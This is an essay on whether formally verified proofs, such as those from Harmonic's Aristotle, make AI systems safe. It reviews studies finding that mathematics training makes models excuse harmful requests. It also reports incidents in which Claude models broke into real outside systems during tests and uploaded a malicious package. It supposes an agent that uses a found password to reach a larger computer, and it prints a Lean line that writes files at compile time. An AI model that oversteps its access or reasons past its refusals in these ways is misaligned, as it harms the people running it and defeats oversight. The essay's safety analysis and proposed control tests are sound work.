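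Harmonic did not write this proposal, and Aristotle would only find the proofs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" to check another AI's proposed actions against a world model of one field, such as an electricity grid. The host of The Cognitive Revolution mentioned in February 2026 that Kathleen Fisher had left to lead ARIA. She shares the hope of Harmonic's founders for fully verified software, starting with critical systems. The big results of autumn 2026, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were also about software and are a long way from a verified grid.

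In 2024, Andrew Dickson criticised formal verification as a route to AI safety in general, rather than Harmonic in particular. He argued that proofs work on symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A proof about a physical system also requires the system's starting state, which nobody can measure in full.

Steve Omohundro, who has worked with the physicist Max Tegmark on provably safe systems, replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has good approximations to it. He also argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be provably safe.

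The second reply is better, because engineers have always kept bridges standing by choosing shapes they could calculate. The first reply led to a long argument about how water freezes. One side held that physicists know what each approximation leaves out. The other held that most useful models owe more to measurement than to fundamental theory, and that nobody could predict the strange forms of ice that appear under high pressure from the basic equations alone. The view that stresses measurement seems right about practice. A measured model can be excellent, but it is reliable only within the range that was measured, and safety proofs matter most when something unusual happens.

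Another participant raised a harder case, which involves no physics. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. The program's author can prove things about the program itself, but proving that it is harmless to every other machine on the internet would require an exact description of all of them, including their bugs.

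Omohundro had a narrower stated aim, which was to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attack by AI. This requires a description of the target and of what the attacker can do. That is still difficult, but it doesn't require a model of everything else.

### "Formal verification is overrated"

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gave a more sympathetic criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that he says about a million developers use. He likes formal verification but thought that many papers claimed too much for it. He made three arguments, without mentioning Harmonic in any of them.

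He began with the models themselves. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, the numbers set during training, which is far more than verification tools could usefully handle. Simplifying the arithmetic doesn't solve this. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a proof that treats them as exact real numbers can be wrong about what the machine does. For example, in ordinary double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0.

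His second argument was that the world model in guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, since somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example was a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

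A machine could meet a weaker requirement today, which is to provably refuse any order that matches a list of known dangerous sequences. This needs only an exact list and an exact rule for comparing orders against it. It wouldn't prove that the DNA is safe, because a new dangerous sequence would pass. People who use formal verification often get a proof this way, by replacing the property they care about with one they can write down.

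His third argument is the closest to Harmonic's business. He broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI. He said that hand-specified programs won't beat machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using unverified systems.

### What cheaper proof changes

In 2024 it was reasonable to object that formal verification was too expensive to matter. The standard example was seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus write that verifying it took years of expert work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification cheaper, since a strict checker makes a model's errors harmless, as Achim also argues. Ten months later, Anthropic and Theorem had their 239 theorems after a few weeks' work. Omohundro had also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems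 at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the Riemann proof is well beyond that level.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists barriers besides price: missing tools and the risk that nobody will adopt verified code once it exists. AI can help build the tools, but it can't make a company replace a system that seems to work.

Hatfield-Dodds's argument about size is weaker than it was. The October proofs took roughly 33 lines per processor instruction. At the same rate per parameter, a model with three billion parameters would need 100 billion lines, about 550 times the length of the whole October study. This is only a rough guide, since parameters are not instructions and the proof might grow much faster than the model, but a proof of that length no longer looks absurd. Proofs about compiled code can also, in principle, follow the processor's own rules for floating-point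 numbers instead of treating the arithmetic as exact.

Finding a theorem worth proving about those parameters is harder. Hatfield-Dodds's example was that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words lie between 0 and 1. This can be proved, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to take the model's advice.

His and Dickson's objections to world models are as strong as they were in 2024. We can't learn what an unknown stretch of RNA does, or how a damaged wing behaves in a storm, just by making proofs easier to produce. AI may well help us find out by designing experiments and looking for places where a model and the measurements disagree, but experiments take time and some are dangerous.

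Achim himself predicted that once AI can supply theories for everything, science will go back to being "data-limited". If he is right, as Aristotle becomes more capable, its usefulness outside mathematics and software will depend increasingly on measurements it cannot make.

A trial on a physical system could test how much this matters in practice. A team would pick something engineers already model well, such as a warehouse full of robots, and publish the world model, the safety specification and a proven limit on the accident rate before switching it on. Independent engineers would then spend a year trying to cause accidents, including by means the team had not considered, and would trace each one to the code, the specification or the world model. The warehouse might well pass, because its owner can fence it off and measure everything inside. Repeating the trial on a public road or in a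 hospital, where nobody controls who comes in, would be more informative.

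## Does correct mathematics make an AI system safe?

If a formal statement matches what people meant and the world model behind it is accurate, people can rely on its proof even if the proof's author was careless or hostile. This is the great strength of Achim's position, since relying on most AI output requires trusting the system that produced it.

If a hostile author can write a valid proof, a valid proof is no evidence that its author behaved well. For example, an AI agent might be asked to prove that a C program never writes outside its memory. During the search, it might find a colleague's password in a file, log in to a larger computer and finish the job there. The proof would still be valid, and the theorem would be the one the customer wanted. The kernel that checks the proof would have accepted the same one from an agent that had stayed on its own machine.

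A proof also doesn't show why the system worked on that problem or what people will do with the result. At the end of his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Achim recommended Aristotle as an experience "where the output is always correct". That fairly describes the proofs, but a user who applies it to the system may stop checking everything else.

### Tenev's answer on safety

When the host asked whether the founders worried about safety, Tenev said they were not very worried yet because "the outputs of our system are constrained". Achim added nothing. Tenev expected the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, since models had begun to run on their own and send requests to other systems. Aristotle couldn't send requests to anyone's email account, but Tenev said Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the model to the outside world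 and the output was no longer just Lean files. He also thought Harmonic was probably not at "the danger frontier" and could learn from other companies' mistakes.

This is a sensible argument, but the safety it describes comes from restricting what the system can output and does not depend on proof. A system that could only output chess moves would be safe for the same reason, even if it played badly. If a system could also send email, proving every theorem it stated would not restore this protection.

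Even a Lean file isn't completely inert, because Lean can run programs while it compiles a file:

```
#eval IO.FS.writeFile "note.txt" "Lean wrote this while compiling"
```

If someone opens a file containing this line in a Lean editor, the line creates a new file on their disk, and a hostile author could do something worse. The remedy is to compile untrusted files on an isolated machine, which again restricts the system rather than proving anything about it.

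Harmonic's October 2026 code product loosens the restriction Tenev described. The company now offers to run Aristotle on every change to a project, on the customer's own machines or private cloud. Its work for the DIII-D laboratory included Verilog, so the output is no longer just Lean files, and some of it may end up running in real devices. Nothing on the product page suggests that Aristotle contacts outside services on its own, so that part of Tenev's condition seems to hold. The page's legal links cover privacy, terms of use and training data, but don't include a safety policy.

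Proof provides some protection here. Aristotle's new version of the C library for large numbers is 31–38% faster than the old one and meets the same specification. If that specification fixes every result, even a malicious author couldn't have made the library return a wrong one. But such a proof normally covers the numbers a library returns, not how long it takes to return them, and attackers have used timing to recover cryptographic keys before.

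### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

Achim said that "mathematics is reasoning", whether someone is solving a physics problem or doing their taxes. He didn't claim that learning mathematics makes an AI behave well, but if it taught a model to reason better about everything, one might hope that the model's judgement would improve too.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that did well at mathematics and found that most had not improved in other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most, so the team trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. The model either tried the problems itself and got a reward for each correct answer (reinforcement learning) or learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning).

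| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.) The last column covers following instructions, answering questions in a conversation, judging how long everyday events take, and spotting made-up statements. The score for spotting made-up statements fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after imitation and rose to 40.7% after reinforcement learning.

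This is encouraging for Harmonic, because Lean can supply the kind of reward that worked. Later studies found less consistent results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train Qwen and Google's Gemma by reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model's skill at logic and puzzles hardly changed unless it trained on them.

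Earlier tests of training by imitation may have been too short to judge it fairly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer with brief training, but found that scores often dip and then recover if training continues. Trained on 20,000 worked mathematics solutions, Qwen3-14B eventually rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on hard science questions.

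So mathematical training can improve other abilities, though nobody can yet predict which ones for a given model. Better abilities also don't necessarily make a model safer. The same worked solutions that improved Qwen's coding made it more likely to help with harmful requests.

### Mathematics and refusal

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on stealing credit card details. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 such requests to models before and after harmless training in mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the retrained ones 60–95% of the time.

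The retrained models could still identify unsafe requests. When Yong and Bach asked them whether the requests were safe, they answered correctly at least 95% of the time. But many then produced reasoning that excused the requests. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nobody had suggested this.

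*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* traces the change to the style of the worked solutions. The researchers trained models on the same problems and final solutions, with and without the long exploratory reasoning that preceded the solutions. Self-justifications such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 6.3% of responses to harmful requests before training, 31.0% after training without the exploration, and 67.3% after training with it. The suggested explanation is that exploration teaches a model to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including refusal rules.

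Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *When Thinking Backfires*, where they trained eight open models on three sets of mathematics problems. The rate of harmful answers rose by about one percentage point on average with the two easier sets and about five with the hardest. The rate didn't change when the models only had to copy text from similar problems, so the reasoning itself seems to matter. The kind of reasoning matters too, since five of the eight models became safer than before when the team edited out shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess.

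The best evidence on the other side is *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025). In that study, reinforcement learning on answers a computer can check lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 points on average, while imitation raised it by 24.8. This appears to strongly support the approach of Achim's company, whose AI learns from Lean's checks on its proofs.

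The average combines models that changed in opposite directions. On the largest set of requests, a mathematics model with weak safeguards gave harmful responses 62.6% of the time before reinforcement learning, 52.6% after one kind and 38.0% after another. The three models that started from versions with much stronger safeguards all got slightly worse: from 14.3% to 14.9%, from 14.3% to 17.1%, and from 9.9% to 15.7%. Some of the models that failed Yong and Bach's test were trained only by reinforcement learning, including Huan and colleagues' own.

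The teams used different models, requests and judges, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 2 on a five-point scale, while Yan and colleagues required at least 3. But the theory in two of the papers suggests what the disagreement may depend on.

Cho and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if reward and safety are statistically independent. Their proof treats each request separately. No response to a harmful request earns a reward, so the ideal trained model would respond to it as before. But a real model uses the same parameters for every request, so training on one can change its response to another.

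Cheng and colleagues' theory allows for this. In their simplified model, a system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. For a new request, each strategy gets a score, which adds up the training problems it can solve and gives more weight to those that resemble the request. If training runs to its limit, only the strategies with the highest score survive, in their original proportions. Write S for the survivors, M for the strategies that suit the new request, and P for the probabilities before training. The chance of picking a suitable strategy afterwards is then

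P(S and M) / P(S).

Cheng and colleagues did not apply this to refusals, but it can easily be extended to them. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and otherwise looks for a way to answer. Refusing scores zero because it never solves a mathematics problem. If the model represents the request as something like a mathematics problem, looking for an answer gets a positive score, so only that strategy survives and the refusal rate falls from 95% to 0%. If the model represents the two as unrelated, both strategies score zero and survive, and the refusal rate stays at 95%.

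Real training stops well short of that limit, and real models presumably lie between the two cases. This would explain why the same kind of training does almost no harm to one model and severe harm to another. If so, one remedy may be to include some problems that a model can solve only by refusing. Yong and Bach did something similar when they added 50 examples of safety reasoning to a small model's training, after which it refused more than 95% of harmful requests.

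Learning mathematics doesn't by itself make a model behave well. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that training models to reason worsened at least one aspect of their trustworthiness, and that models trained by imitation also refused many more harmless requests. The damage seems easy to repair, at least on tests like these.

None of these studies tested Aristotle. A direct experiment would start with a model that reliably refuses harmful requests and train three copies of it on the same mathematics: one with Lean judging whole proofs, one with rewards for correct final answers, and one that only imitates text. If the Lean-trained model still refused as often as the one trained to imitate text, Harmonic could say that its training method does no harm, but it would need to find an improvement over the original model to say that the method helps.

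### Claude's proofs and Claude's break-ins

Tenev's forecast about cybersecurity came true within six months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

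That same month an Anthropic model completed the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in November Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both proofs are as reliable as any existing mathematics despite the break-ins, which remain just as worrying.

The comparison is limited because Claude is a general agent that can use a computer, and the testers told it to attack things. A system confined to Lean could not have uploaded the package, whatever its goals, so the incidents partly support Tenev's approach. But they also expose its weak point, because the testers wrongly thought they had restricted what Claude could reach. Anyone who relies on restricted output needs evidence that the restriction works, and a proof about a piece of C code doesn't provide it.

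Some mathematical results can do damage without any break-in. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength. Halving 128-bit strength would divide an attacker's work by 2⁶⁴. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

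Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, so finding the attack made people safer. But if HAWK had been protecting bank transfers and a criminal had found the same attack, the mathematics would have been equally correct, and the kernel would still accept a proof that the attack works.

Aristotle's counterexamples pose a milder form of this problem. An engineer needs them to fix bugs, but an attacker could use them to start building exploits. Restricting the output to Lean wouldn't help much, because a counterexample written in Lean still contains the dangerous information.

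### Safety research has no kernel

Some of the research on how to make AI safe consists of theorems, and mathematically gifted AI might help with that part. But much of the research requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and no program can check that judgement.

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test of this kind of judgement. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, and the AI has to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

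A test of 92 pairs can't show that models are getting worse at this, and the experts may have been wrong about some of the proposals. No one can check which answer is right the way they can check a proof. This makes it harder to improve the models, because the method that made Aristotle good at mathematics depends on a checker that can reject every bad attempt.

### What Achim could reply

Achim could answer that this is too much to expect of proof. He doesn't need Aristotle to behave well if verified software makes the misconduct of other AIs less dangerous. Anthropic argues similarly for its own verification work, saying that most software is full of bugs, that AI can now easily find and exploit them, and that the standard defences are no longer sufficient.

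This is a strong reply. Most defences get weaker as attackers get cleverer, but a proof that no input can make a program overwrite its memory applies to every input, including those that only a superintelligence would think of. If the model of the machine is accurate, the proof rules out that kind of attack, and the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants.

Formally verified software can still be attacked in ways the proof doesn't cover. An attacker with a stolen password can log in to a verified server. A perfect implementation of HAWK would still have had HAWK's weakness. A proof that a package repository's own software never crashes would not have kept out the malicious package that Claude uploaded, which was a danger to anyone who trusted the repository.

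Achim could add that a narrow prover is safer than a general agent. That is probably true, for Tenev's reason, but customers will often use the two together. Harmonic opens its page with the line "Your agents write more code than your team can review" and offers Aristotle as the check on those agents. At best, this arrangement would let people use an untrusted agent, however unreliable, provided that it could affect the world only through code that had passed the check. This is close to the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI, applied to software.

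To test whether it works, a team could ask a capable model to act as a hostile programmer and write useful C code with something harmful hidden in it, while Aristotle checks every change against properties that ordinary engineers had written beforehand. The team would count how many of the harmful changes got through, and how many of those a person could have caught by reading only the theorems. The team would also let the hostile model look for ways around the check, since the Claude incidents suggest that a capable agent may find unintended ones.
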